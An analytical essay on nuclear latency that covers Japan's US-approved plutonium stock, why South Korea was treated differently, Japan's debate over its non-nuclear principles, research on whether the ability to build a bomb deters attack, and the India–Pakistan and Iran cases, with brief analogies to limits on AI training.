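The United States had a say because it supplied most of Japan's reactor fuel. Under a 1968 agreement, Japan could reprocess that fuel only if both governments determined that safeguards would work. By early 1977 Japan had built a reprocessing plant at Tokai with French technology and was about to start it.

Early in his presidency, Jimmy Carter wanted to stop the spread of plutonium, which India had obtained from a research reactor and used in its 1974 nuclear explosion. In April 1977 he indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States and pressed other countries to hold back too. Japan's government protested that it had almost no oil or uranium of its own and that Washington was treating European allies better. Mike Mansfield, the American ambassador in Tokyo, warned Carter that the dispute could damage the alliance.

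The two governments compromised that September. Japan could reprocess 99 tonnes of fuel over two years. In return, it postponed a plant for making pure plutonium oxide and agreed to study ways of keeping plutonium mixed with uranium. It later adopted such a process, which is why so much of the domestic stock is now MOX powder. Anyone who wanted to make a bomb from the mixture would first have to separate the plutonium chemically, but that would take only days or weeks.

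For the next decade Japan had to keep asking for extensions. A new agreement, which took effect in 1988, gave Japan advance consent for 30 years instead. Japan could reprocess American-origin fuel at listed plants, use the plutonium and send fuel to Europe without a separate American decision each time. The United States kept a right to suspend the consent if it saw a significantly greater risk of proliferation or a threat to its security. Officials at the Pentagon and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had misgivings, but a Senate attempt to block the agreement failed.

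The agreement's 30-year term ended in July 2018. Neither government asked for a new negotiation, so the agreement and the consent it gave continued automatically, but either side can now end the agreement with six months' notice. Two weeks after the term ended, Japan's Atomic Energy Commission promised to reduce the plutonium stock and never let it exceed its existing level.

### Inspections and the promise to shrink the stock

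Japan accepts IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material, as well as the Additional Protocol. In June 2026 the IAEA again reached what it calls the broader conclusion, its most favourable finding about a country, which it first reached for Japan in 2004. This means inspectors found no sign that Japan had diverted declared material or had undeclared material or activities.

Accounting alone could not support that finding at a large reprocessing plant. The IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of about 1 percent in such plants, which at Rokkasho's full output would be 64 kg of plutonium a year, enough for eight bombs. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras, seals and an on-site laboratory, and are always present while the plant is operating.

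The difficulty had already appeared at Tokai. In January 2003 the government announced that the plant had recovered 206 kg less plutonium than expected since 1977, enough for about 25 bombs. A review attributed much of the gap to waste and radioactive decay but left 59 kg unexplained. Measurement error is the most likely reason, and no evidence of diversion emerged. Even so, a gap of seven significant quantities would have caused an international crisis if it had occurred in a country that Washington distrusted, whereas Japan received its first broader conclusion in 2004.

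Japan's openness also has limits. Japan has published its holdings every year since 1994, in more detail than international guidelines require. But Matsukubo, in *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory*, complains that the figures for 2022 onwards combine the holdings of two operators, which earlier reports had listed plant by plant. He expects the accounts to become more obscure if Rokkasho opens, even though outsiders would then need more information.

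Progress on the 2018 promise has been slow. The stock was 47.3 tonnes at the end of 2017 and 45.7 tonnes a year later (The Japan Times, 2019). It has since fallen to 44.4 tonnes, only 6 percent below its 2017 level after eight years. Japanese reactors did not begin using any new plutonium fuel in 2025. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) expects the Takahama plant to use about 0.7 tonnes in the fiscal year to March 2027.

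Rokkasho could reverse that decline quickly. If it separated 3.2 tonnes a year while reactors used only 0.7, the stock would grow by 2.5 tonnes a year and pass its 2017 level in about 14 months. The commission's principles allow reprocessing only as fast as reactors can use the plutonium, so Japan would have to find many more reactors that can burn it, run Rokkasho slowly or break the promise.

### The option some officials wanted to keep

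A decade before the Tokai dispute, between 1967 and 1970, the Japanese cabinet's intelligence office had a small group of scholars study whether Japan could and should build nuclear weapons. The first part of their work, finished in 1968, found that making a few plutonium bombs would be possible and fairly easy.

The second part of the study, from January 1970, advised against building a bomb. A Japanese bomb would alarm China, the Soviet Union and the United States, and it would be expensive and unpopular at home. It would also protect Japan poorly, because a handful of hydrogen bombs could destroy the few cities where most of its people and industry were crowded. The Asahi Shimbun revealed the study in 1994.

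A 1969 Foreign Ministry planning paper recommended that Japan do without nuclear weapons for the time being, but always keep the economic and technical potential to make them and prevent outsiders from interfering with that potential. This was clearly hedging, although no cabinet adopted the paper as policy.

Politicians have occasionally made the same point in public. In 2002 Ichiro Ozawa, an opposition leader, said Japan had enough plutonium in its power stations for thousands of warheads. In 2011 Shigeru Ishiba, a former defence minister who later became prime minister, said Japan did not need nuclear weapons but should keep its reactors as a tacit deterrent, because they would let it make a warhead fairly quickly.

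These statements show that some influential people valued the option, but not that Japan built its plutonium industry for that purpose. Japan also has a more mundane reason to keep the industry going. *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that cooling pools at Japanese power stations were nearly 80 percent full in December 2025. Aomori, the prefecture that includes Rokkasho, accepted used fuel on the understanding that the plant would reprocess it, and a 1998 agreement provides for the fuel's removal if the project fails. If Japan gave up reprocessing, power companies might have to take the fuel back with nowhere to put it.

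### Why Japan and not South Korea

South Korea is a useful comparison for explaining why Washington has tolerated Japan's plutonium, because the two countries are similar in many ways but Washington never gave South Korea the same consent.

| | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| American treaty ally | Yes | Yes |
| First IAEA broader conclusion | 2004 | 2008 |
| Reactors available for power | 15 restarted since 2011 | About 26 |
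| Reprocessing plant in 1977 | Finished | Order cancelled in 1976 |
| Past weapons activity | Secret studies | Weapons programme in the 1970s |
| Public view of a national bomb | Mostly opposed | Mostly in favour |
| American advance consent to reprocess | Since 1988 | None |

The American alliance no doubt made Japan's plutonium less worrying to Washington, because Japan relied on American protection and had much to lose by building a bomb. But South Korea has the same kind of alliance, so this explains why Washington treated Japan differently from Iran but not why it treated Japan differently from South Korea.

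Transparency explains Washington's different treatment of Japan and South Korea only slightly better. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000 and separated a little plutonium in the early 1980s. Those experiments gave Washington a reason to remain cautious, but they cannot explain the original decision, because Japan had already had advance consent for 16 years when South Korea disclosed them. South Korea has since earned the IAEA's broader conclusion too.

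A plausible civilian purpose mattered more in 1977 than it does now. Many governments then expected uranium to run short and thought fast reactors, which can make more plutonium than they use, would solve the problem. Yamaguchi notes that Japan's fast reactor failed. Britain, Germany and the United States gave up reprocessing, largely because it was expensive and difficult. South Korea, which runs more reactors than Japan, now has at least as good a commercial case for enriching uranium, but neither country has a strong commercial case for separating plutonium.

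Japan and South Korea differ more clearly in public opinion. Memories of Hiroshima and Nagasaki made it politically dangerous for any Japanese government to propose building a bomb, whereas about seven in ten South Koreans regularly tell pollsters that they want their country to have one. However, public opinion can change in less time than it takes to close a reprocessing plant.

South Korea and Japan also differed in history and timing. South Korea's military ruler, Park Chung-hee, began a weapons programme in the early 1970s and tried to buy a French reprocessing plant. Washington forced him to cancel the order in 1976, a year before it accepted Japan's finished plant. Stopping a purchase was much easier than telling an ally to abandon an expensive plant that was ready to run. In a 1992 joint declaration with North Korea, South Korea also promised to have no enrichment or reprocessing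 plants. North Korea broke the declaration, but Washington had another reason to hold Seoul to it.

These differences explain the original decision reasonably well, but they are less convincing as a reason for keeping the same rule half a century later, and here the charge of favouritism has some force. Kim (2026), in *South Korea Has Outgrown Washington's Nuclear Rules*, accepts that the early risks were real but argues that South Korea and the fuel market have changed. The current US–South Korean agreement, from 2015, gives no advance consent to enrich uranium or separate plutonium.

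Washington has recently moved towards Seoul's position. After Donald Trump met President Lee Jae Myung in October 2025, the United States declared in a joint fact sheet that it supported a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, within American law. Formal talks on carrying out the summit agreements opened in Seoul on 2 June 2026 (Park, 2026, *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*). By July the talks were going more slowly than expected, according to a Korean-language analysis (Yoo, 2026).

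Levite and Dalton point out that many South Korean politicians openly want latency as a step towards a weapons option. Eliot Kang, a former American official, warned that talk of nuclear arms could complicate the negotiations (Lee 2026, *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*). Japan's officials mostly kept such thoughts to secret papers.

Seoul's supporters can also point to Saudi Arabia. The Korea Times' *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) objects that Washington was willing to let the Saudis pursue enrichment while still restricting South Korea's established nuclear industry. A day after the Saudi deal was signed, Trump said it depended on Saudi recognition of Israel, a condition unrelated to safeguards. The editorial is hardly neutral, but it is right that technical merit did not decide who received permission.

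### China's complaint

China has objected to Japan's plutonium for years. Its diplomats say the stock far exceeds any civilian need and could supply more than a thousand warheads, and they point to Japanese politicians who want the bomb. Japan replies that it publishes its holdings voluntarily, that all the material is under safeguards, and that the IAEA has found nothing wrong.

China is right that Japan has a surplus, since Japan's reactors did not start using any new plutonium fuel in 2025 and the country did not need 44 tonnes of it that year. Japan has the better answer on verification. Its latest report includes a Cabinet Office table of civil plutonium around the world that lists China's stock as "Unreported", which weakens China's claim to be defending transparency. The missing figure doesn't settle whether Japan's stock is excessive, because the reporting guidelines are voluntary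 and China already has nuclear weapons.

### The review of the non-nuclear principles

China's complaints have grown louder since Sanae Takaichi became Japan's prime minister in October 2025. Japan's three non-nuclear principles are that it will not possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into the country. Prime Minister Eisaku Sato announced them in December 1967, according to The Korea Daily's *Japan nuclear policy* (2026). Less than three years earlier, Sato had privately told President Lyndon Johnson that Japan should have nuclear weapons if China did. Parliament endorsed the principles in 1971 but has never made them law.

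In November 2025 Takaichi declined to promise parliament that a new national security strategy would keep the three non-nuclear principles. The next month an unnamed security official in the prime minister's office told reporters that Japan should have its own nuclear weapons, and the government responded that its policy had not changed. At the Hiroshima and Nagasaki ceremonies in August 2026, Takaichi described the principles as current policy but did not pledge to maintain them. CGTN's *Takaichi's nuclear ambiguity signals Japan's remilitarization drive* (2026) criticized this omission.

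The actual proposal is narrower. In June, the Japan Innovation Party, the junior coalition partner, called for a "realistic review" of the ban on bringing nuclear weapons into Japan. Citing the Mainichi Shimbun, Xinhua's *Japan PM's Office pressed JIP to go further in calling for review* (2026) reported that the prime minister's office had encouraged the party to go further. One reason is that the United States expects to deploy a nuclear-armed cruise missile at sea after 2032, on submarines that might visit Japanese ports.

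By November the government was considering letting nuclear weapons into Japan in emergencies while keeping its three non-nuclear principles, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026). The wording would draw on a 2010 statement by Katsuya Okada, then foreign minister, that if Japan's security depended on a temporary visit by an American ship carrying nuclear weapons, the government of the day would have to decide at its own political risk and explain its decision to the public.

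An exception would openly allow some of what Japan once accepted in secret. Lu (2026), in *Revising the Three Non-Nuclear Principles*, a column for China's state news agency, recalls that Tokyo and Washington had a Cold War understanding allowing nuclear-armed ships into Japanese ports. Lu nevertheless calls changing the principles the easiest first step towards Japan's own nuclear ambitions. The Japanese government instead argues that American protection will work better if American ships can use Japanese ports in a crisis.

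The government's argument is more plausible for port visits. A visiting American submarine would give Japan no plutonium or warhead design, and stronger American protection gives it less reason to build a bomb. Lu's worry is more plausible if one exception makes the next easier. The government is also considering dropping the principles from the preamble to its arms-export rules, according to Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026), and even some members of the ruling party have doubts about that. In a Chinese-language report, Li (2026) noted that, as of 5 December, the government still planned to revise its three security documents by the end of the year.

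### Which conditions were technical

Some of the conditions for tolerating Japan's plutonium were technical, meaning that inspectors or engineers could check them. Japan declared its plants, accepted the Additional Protocol, kept its plutonium mixed with uranium and published its totals. It also left most of the stock in Europe, though largely for commercial reasons. Other countries could copy nearly all of this, and South Korea has already met the inspection standard.

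None of these measures gave other governments much time to respond to a diversion. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within about a month, but assumes that turning it into bomb parts could take as little as a week. Meeting the one-year breakout standard applied to Iran would have required Japan to give up almost its entire domestic stock, which nobody asked it to do. The United States wanted assurance that the plutonium had not been diverted, and relied on the alliance and Japanese politics to prevent diversion.

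The decisive conditions were therefore political: an ally's promise of protection, a public that disliked the bomb, a reprocessing plant that existed before Washington changed its policy, and a US government willing to believe Japan's explanations. Japan cannot secure all of these through good accounting. The United States could end the 1988 agreement with six months' notice even if inspectors had accounted for every kilogram of Japan's plutonium.

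## Whether the ability to build a weapon deters

When Shigeru Ishiba called Japan's reactors a tacit deterrent in 2011, he assumed that a country can deter an attack with a weapon it has not built. Officials elsewhere have assumed the same. In March 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. He said that whether Yugoslavia had to start making a bomb depended "least of all on Yugoslavia". Ten years later El País reported that Spanish officials thought their ability to build a bomb deterred countries in North Africa.

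No country invaded Yugoslavia or Spain in those years, but perhaps none intended to. Such statements help explain why governments want nuclear latency, but they are poor evidence that it deters attack.

### Rearming after disarmament

The idea goes back to 1946, when a US government committee proposed putting dangerous nuclear plants under an international authority. In its Acheson–Lilienthal Report, the committee admitted that a few United Nations guards could not stop a government from seizing the plants on its own soil. It relied on spreading the plants among countries, so that if one country seized its share, the others would not be at a disadvantage because they would have similar plants. In *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents* (2024), Christopher Ford describes this as countries deterring each other through latency. Ford, who ran non-proliferation policy at the State Department in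 Donald Trump's first term, is mostly sceptical of the idea.

In *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament*, a 1962 article in Foreign Affairs, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that any serious war between disarmed countries could become a race to rearm, because disarmament cannot erase the knowledge of how to build weapons. He thought the stability of a disarmed world would depend on whether a head start in that race decided the outcome.

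Suppose two disarmed countries are in a crisis and each suspects the other of preparing to rebuild its bombs. If the one that finished first could use a month's lead to destroy the other's factories, both would have a reason to start at once, and either might attack with conventional weapons before the race began. If the slower country could still finish, a month's lead would matter little, so both could wait and the slower one would be fairly safe. Equal speed therefore doesn't guarantee peace, because two equally fast countries would still race if a week's lead were decisive.

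In *The Abolition* (1984), Jonathan Schell, a writer who campaigned for disarmament, proposed that the nuclear powers dismantle their warheads but keep the means to rebuild them. He called this "weaponless deterrence". Schell expected leaders to see that aggression would still end in nuclear war, just as experienced chess players stop a game when they see checkmate coming, whether it is two moves away or four. In the 1990s Michael Mazarr, an American defence scholar, developed a similar scheme called virtual nuclear arsenals. Its great attraction was that an unassembled bomb can't go off by accident or be used in response to a false alarm.

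Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist who thought nuclear weapons had kept the peace, made the main objection. He expected states to rush to rearm for fear that a rival would exploit a moment of superiority. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn had called such a contest a "mobilization war". Mazarr conceded in 1997 that the concept was still too undeveloped for anyone to make a final case for it.

The one long head start in nuclear weapons was less decisive than Waltz's objection implies. The United States had nuclear weapons for four years before the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, and it did not use them to stop the Soviet programme. But the United States had few bombs at first, and the Soviet Union had a huge army in Europe, so two thoroughly disarmed countries might behave differently.

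Schelling's question also applies to an AI agreement that lets its parties keep their chips. Suppose two parties resumed training on the same day, one with 100,000 H100s and the other with 50,000. If the forbidden system took an illustrative 10²⁷ operations, the first would finish about four months ahead. That lead would be decisive if the finished system could disable the other party's data centres, but much less so if its owner needed years to turn it into military or economic power. One crude atomic bomb could not have disarmed a large country, whereas the case for banning superintelligence rests on the fear that it could do something comparable or worse. If that fear is right, an AI race would be less stable than a nuclear one.

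### A threat that has to survive the attack

Schell and Mazarr wrote about a world in which nobody had assembled weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann, who also led the work on the plant dataset, asks in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) what latency does for a country while others keep their arsenals. He distinguishes three kinds of threat.

| Fuhrmann's term | What the state threatens | Main weakness |
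|---|---|---|
| Deterrence by proliferation | To build nuclear weapons and keep them | Little effect on a rival that expects a bomb anyway |
| Deterrence by delayed attack | To build a weapon and use it on the attacker | The attacker may win, or destroy the plants, first |
| Deterrence by doubt | To use a weapon that it might already have | The suspicion may itself provoke an attack |

A country with a working arsenal can retaliate on the day of the attack. A latent one has to keep its material, equipment and specialists out of the attacker's reach, finish a weapon and, if it means to use it, deliver it, while the attacker tries to stop it. If the attacker wants to conquer the country or overthrow its government, the country must do this before its government falls. Germany and the Soviet Union conquered Poland in 1939 in little more than a month. *Influence Without Arms* (Fuhrmann 2024),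 a talk about the book of the same name, estimates that for latency to help against a fast invasion, the country would probably have to be within days of a bomb.

Iraq tried this in 1990. Saddam Hussein ordered a crash nuclear programme that August, just after invading Kuwait, and hoped to have a crude weapon by April 1991. The American-led coalition began bombing on 17 January, and the war was over by the end of February. Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, had worried that Iraq might already have a nuclear device, so the doubt had some deterrent effect, but the coalition attacked anyway.

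The ability to build a weapon has a better chance of deterring a limited air strike, because the government survives and has time to rebuild. Fuhrmann argues that a country with enrichment or reprocessing plants is usually hard to disarm, since it tends to have many sites and can move some of the equipment. Libya moved its centrifuges in 2002 because it feared an attack. Before the Gulf War, an Iraqi scientist, Mahdi Obeidi, buried centrifuge parts under a rose bush in his garden. Bombing can't destroy knowledge, and attackers may hesitate to hit working plants that could spread radioactive material. Fuhrmann adds in the talk that AI could weaken this protection if it helped attackers find facilities.

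It can also be hard for a state to protect its nuclear programme from attack while reassuring other states. Japan tells inspectors where its plutonium is, which calms its neighbours but would give an attacker a list of targets. Iran's hidden equipment is harder to bomb, but hiding it makes others suspect that Iran is already building a weapon.

Even an attacker that expects the threat to survive may discount it because it is delayed. A leader who orders an attack gets the credit now, while the target may not finish its bomb until that leader has left office. Delay matters less if the threat is a nuclear strike, because losing a city next year is still a catastrophe. But few would believe that threat unless the target's survival was at stake.

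Michael Quinlan, a former British defence official, doubted that leaders would think so far ahead, but some do. In May 1982, during the Falklands War, staff at the US National Security Council warned that a humiliating defeat would almost guarantee that Argentina sought nuclear weapons. Britain still went on to win the war.

A simple inequality shows when deterrence by proliferation should work. Let p₁ be the chance that a country will have a bomb within a few years if somebody attacks it, and p₀ the chance if nobody does. Let C be the cost to the attacker of facing a nuclear-armed enemy, and G the net gain it expects from the attack apart from any effect on the nuclear programme. The attack pays if:

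G > (p₁ − p₀) × C

Suppose p₁ is 50 percent. If the country probably wouldn't build a bomb in peacetime, and p₀ is 10 percent, attacking it raises the risk of a bomb by 40 points, so the attacker needs a gain worth more than 0.4C. If the country is already racing to build a bomb, and p₀ is 90 percent, the same attack lowers the risk by 40 points and may be worthwhile even without any other benefit.

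The same plants can therefore deter an attack or invite one, depending on what the rival thinks the country will do if left alone. Fuhrmann and the political scientist Sarah Kreps count 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered preventive attacks on nuclear plants. Getting closer to a bomb makes a country more likely to build one after an attack, but it may also convince others that the country will build one even if left alone.

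### What the statistical studies found

Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) used their list of enrichment and reprocessing plants to test whether latent countries got into fewer disputes. For each year from 1945 to 2000, they examined pairs of countries in both directions, so India threatening Pakistan was a separate observation from Pakistan threatening India. They looked at whether one country started a militarised dispute with the other, meaning that it threatened, displayed or used force. They did not count countries that already had the bomb as latent.

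With the other variables in the model held at their averages, latent countries were nearly 40 percent less likely to be targeted. This is a relative reduction in an already small risk, since most pairs of countries have no dispute in most years. Latent countries also seemed 77 percent more likely to start disputes, but this result disappeared once the model accounted for whether they were trying to build a bomb. Fuhrmann and Tkach called the findings preliminary and did not claim to have shown that latency caused the difference.

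Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared measures of latency with a range of military and bargaining outcomes and wrote that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They also thought that the enrichment plants Iran kept under the 2015 deal were more likely to harm its economy and security than to help them, and that the deal's opponents therefore had less to fear from the plants than they supposed.

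Fuhrmann's 2024 book replaced the question of whether latency deters with the question of when it does. The statistical chapter, Fuhrmann (2024), in *Reaping Rewards*, covers fatal disputes, international crises, foreign policy preferences and American troop deployments. The design compares what happened after a country became latent with what happened over the same years in similar cases where nobody did. In its simplest form, with Y as the outcome, the estimate is:

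Effect = (Y after − Y before) for the new latent state − (Y after − Y before) for the comparison

In an invented example, a country has six crises in the decade before its first plant and three in the decade after, while similar countries go from five to four. The estimated effect is a drop of three minus a drop of one, or two fewer crises. Comparing the changes removes the influence of permanent differences between the countries and of trends that affect them all, such as the end of the Cold War.

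The book also separates countries by their aims. Fuhrmann (2025) explains in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* that a programme is "unrestrained" if the leaders have decided to build a bomb, give this high priority, have broad support at home and don't intend to turn back. Any other programme is restrained, even if the leaders have given some thought to building a weapon.

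In one test, Fuhrmann measured how similarly rival governments voted at the United Nations from 1946 to 2010. When one rival acquired a plant, the two governments' positions became 8 to 12 percent more similar for at least six years if its programme was restrained, but 10 to 32 percent less similar if it was unrestrained. Restrained latent states also had fewer crises, while unrestrained ones deterred conflict less reliably and ran a significant risk of preventive attack.

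UN votes are an odd measure of deterrence, since a government that votes with a country one year can still attack it the next. The result on crises is more direct evidence, but both findings agree with the inequality above.

### Why the studies disagree

*Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) counted 32 countries that have had enrichment or reprocessing plants, only five of which had never had a weapons programme. Long rivalries, alliances and economic capacity helped to explain which countries acquired latency, while energy needs generally did not. If threatened countries are the ones that acquire latency, latent countries will have more disputes than others even if latency protects them.

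Comparing the average risk of latent countries with that of other countries can mislead if more of the latent ones are threatened. Suppose latency cuts every country's yearly risk of a dispute by a quarter, from 20 to 15 percent for threatened countries and from 2 to 1.5 percent for safe ones. If 80 percent of latent countries are threatened, their average risk is 12.3 percent. If only 20 percent of other countries are threatened, their average risk is 5.6 percent. The average for latent countries is more than twice as high, even though latency reduced the risk for each of them.

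The bias can also make latency look like a stronger deterrent than it is. Canada and the Netherlands had enrichment or reprocessing plants, but they had few enemies likely to attack them, for reasons that had little to do with the plants. Leaving out early attacks has the same effect. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, but a definition of latency based on enrichment and reprocessing plants doesn't count reactors. If a country loses its reactor before it builds such a plant, it never enters the latent group, and the attack isn't counted as a failure of latent deterrence.

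Fuhrmann's before-and-after comparison accounts well for permanent differences between countries but poorly for sudden changes. If a government starts to enrich uranium because it foresees a crisis, the crisis will come after enrichment begins, even though enrichment did not cause it.

Findings also depend on which outcomes researchers count. The standard list of militarised disputes includes a day in January 2006 when Russian aircraft briefly entered Japanese airspace. Nobody would expect Japan to build a bomb over that, so no threat to do so could have prevented it. Counting many such incidents can hide an effect on serious attacks, but restricting a study to serious attacks leaves few cases. Coercion is a different outcome, and it includes economic sanctions. A plant could easily bring on sanctions and still discourage invasion, in which case both sides of the debate would be partly right.

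The division into restrained and unrestrained programmes probably explains more of the disagreement than any other factor, because an average over both kinds can be positive, negative or near zero depending on the mix. But the division also introduces a weakness, because Fuhrmann could code only what each latent state was doing, while deterrence depends on what its rivals believed. Officials within one rival government can disagree about that, as some Israelis did with Benjamin Netanyahu about Iran. After an attack, it would be too easy to decide that the programme must have looked unrestrained. Fuhrmann now regards the book's statistics as secondary to its 20 case studies.

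On balance, the evidence suggests that latency modestly benefits countries with working plants and convincingly peaceful intentions, but the evidence gives a government under serious threat little reason to rely on latency alone.

### India and Pakistan before the tests

India and Pakistan came closest to practising deterrence with unassembled weapons. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and did not test again for 24 years. Pakistan was enriching uranium by the 1980s, and its president, Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, told Time magazine in March 1987 that the country could build a bomb whenever it wished. In 1992 its foreign secretary, Shahryar Khan, told the Washington Post that Pakistan had all the components of a nuclear device.

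Jasjit Singh, a retired air commodore who ran a defence institute in New Delhi, recommended "recessed deterrence" for India. India would let others know that it could assemble and deploy nuclear weapons at short notice, but would deploy none in peacetime. George Perkovich, an American scholar, wanted India and Pakistan to make such restraint explicit. He argued in *A Nuclear Third Way in South Asia* (Foreign Policy, 1993) that Washington should stop demanding that they give up their nuclear capability, which neither would do, and instead help them stabilise "non-weaponised deterrence".

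Such an arrangement is hard to verify, because a team could put a bomb together in hours or days. To prove that nobody had done so, a government would have to show outsiders where it kept the parts, and an enemy could then destroy them.

By the early 1990s India and Pakistan were past the threshold as Levite and Dalton define it, because they had already made weapons or parts for them. South Asia is therefore an easy test for latent deterrence. If it had failed there, where weapons were perhaps days away, it would hardly work for a country that needed six months.

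India and Pakistan had two serious crises in these years. In the winter of 1986–87 India held an enormous military exercise, Brasstacks, near the Pakistani border, and Pakistan moved forces forward. They agreed in early February to begin pulling back. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who led Pakistan's enrichment work, had told an Indian journalist in late January that Pakistan could make a bomb, but the interview appeared only on 1 March. Khan's threat was therefore published too late to explain the agreement, though Indian leaders may have had other warnings.

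The 1990 crisis is better evidence. Pakistan was supporting a rebellion in Indian-controlled Kashmir, and both armies reinforced the area. The American journalist Seymour Hersh later wrote that the two countries had come close to nuclear war. American diplomats serving there at the time disagreed and said they had seen no preparations for one. The political scientist Devin Hagerty argued that war had not come because each government believed the other could quickly assemble nuclear weapons. That is plausible, but there are other explanations. India was busy with the rebellion, and Robert Gates, whom President George H. W. Bush sent to calm both sides, reportedly told Pakistan's leaders they would lose any war.

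The absence of full-scale war between India and Pakistan in the decade after 1986 is weak evidence for deterrence, because they had also avoided one from 1972 to 1986, and for most of that period Pakistan could not have assembled a bomb. India's nuclear capability also did not stop Pakistan from helping the rebels in Kashmir.

Restraint had clearer benefits outside the crises. In December 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of them every year. This reduced the incentive to strike first, at least on paper. India also avoided broad American sanctions until it tested in 1998. Pakistan benefited less, because the United States cut off most aid in October 1990, when President Bush would no longer certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device.

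### Why the restraint ended

India's restraint ended partly because India was also concerned about China, which had nuclear weapons and had defeated it in a border war in 1962. A Pakistani promise of restraint would not have affected China's arsenal, and many Indian strategists doubted that untested bombs would deter Beijing.

Diplomacy also gave India a reason to test soon. In 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely, which made the division between states with and without nuclear weapons permanent. The following year negotiators finished a treaty banning all nuclear tests, which could not take effect unless India ratified it. Indian scientists who wanted to test new designs saw that they might lose their chance. The prime minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, had already held back from a test in 1995 after American satellites spotted the preparations and Washington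 protested.

The Bharatiya Janata Party, which had promised to make India an open nuclear power, took office in March 1998 and tested on 11 and 13 May. Pakistan tested on 28 and 30 May, although President Bill Clinton had offered it aid if it refrained. India's leaders must have expected Pakistan to test, but they went ahead anyway. Pakistan's threat to arm did little to deter India because India assumed that Pakistan already had the bomb in all but name, so p₀ in the inequality was close to 100 percent.

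Openly testing nuclear weapons did not bring peace between India and Pakistan either. In 1999 Pakistani soldiers crossed the line dividing Kashmir, and the two countries fought a limited war at Kargil. Since tested weapons did not prevent that war, it would be unfair to blame the previous decade's fighting on the lack of assembled ones.

The test ban is a warning for anyone negotiating a limit on AI. A government that has accepted staying below a threshold may rush to cross it when a treaty is about to rule that out permanently. Long public negotiations over a training limit could similarly prompt developers to finish their largest runs before the limit took effect.

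### Ford's doubts and the reply to them

Ford has long argued that actual weapons deter better than potential ones, and doubts that mutual latency would be stable if every country disarmed. Almost any reasonably advanced country could build a bomb if it wanted to, so latency is too common to explain much by itself. How close a country is to a bomb and who governs it matter more. Iran's enrichment plants, for example, worry far more people than Germany's share in a uranium enrichment company.

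Fuhrmann replies that these critics use the wrong comparison. An arsenal surely deters better than an enrichment plant, but most governments that rely on latency are choosing between a plant and nothing, or want to avoid the drawbacks of a bomb. A plant can still be useful to them. Fuhrmann also thinks that latency helps non-proliferation on the whole, because it gives anxious governments an option short of building weapons. If latency had no political value, more of them might build weapons.

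This is a good answer to the claim that latency is useless, but Ford doesn't quite claim that. He allows that Japan's plutonium might make China more cautious, and would rather see Japan latent than armed or defenceless. The remaining disagreement is about how far to rely on the effect. For 24 years India's record supports Fuhrmann's view of latency as a middle option, and after that it supports Ford's doubts.

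*Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (Fuhrmann, August 2026) still named Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as particularly well placed to benefit from latent deterrence. All three can make fissile material, and few outsiders think any of them is racing to build a bomb. They are also American allies, so it would be hard to tell how much of any deterrence came from their ability to make fissile material rather than from American protection.

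In December 2024 Ford cited Iran as an example of deterrence through latency, saying that its closeness to a bomb had at least partly deterred President Joe Biden, who opposed an Israeli strike on Iranian nuclear sites. Israel attacked those sites the following June, and the United States joined in.

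## Iran from 2025 to 2026: when threshold status was not tolerated

When Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, Iran had no known nuclear weapon, but it could have enriched enough uranium for one within days. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent that day. If enriched further, about 42 kg of this uranium would be enough for one bomb, so Iran had enough for ten.

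The day before the attack, the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. The finding concerned undeclared sites where inspectors had found traces of uranium, not the uranium enriched to 60 percent, which Iran had declared and which the NPT does not forbid. Rauf (2025), in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, links the traces to work that Iran abandoned in the early 2000s. Inspectors did not find Iran's explanations technically credible, but they found no credible sign of a current weapons programme.

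On 12 June Iran also declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Esfahan. Inspectors arranged to visit it the next day, but the bombing started first, and they have still not seen it.

### From the first strikes to the second war

Israel bombed Iran for 12 days, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. On 2 July Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

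On 9 September, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi and Iranian foreign minister Abbas Araghchi agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, including at the bombed sites, but set no timetable. Britain, France and Germany had already started the 2015 deal's procedure for restoring UN sanctions, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. Iran responded by declaring the Cairo agreement void.

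Iran formally ended the arrangement on 20 November, after the IAEA's board passed another resolution demanding access and information. By then, Iran had let inspectors return to undamaged sites but not to damaged ones (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

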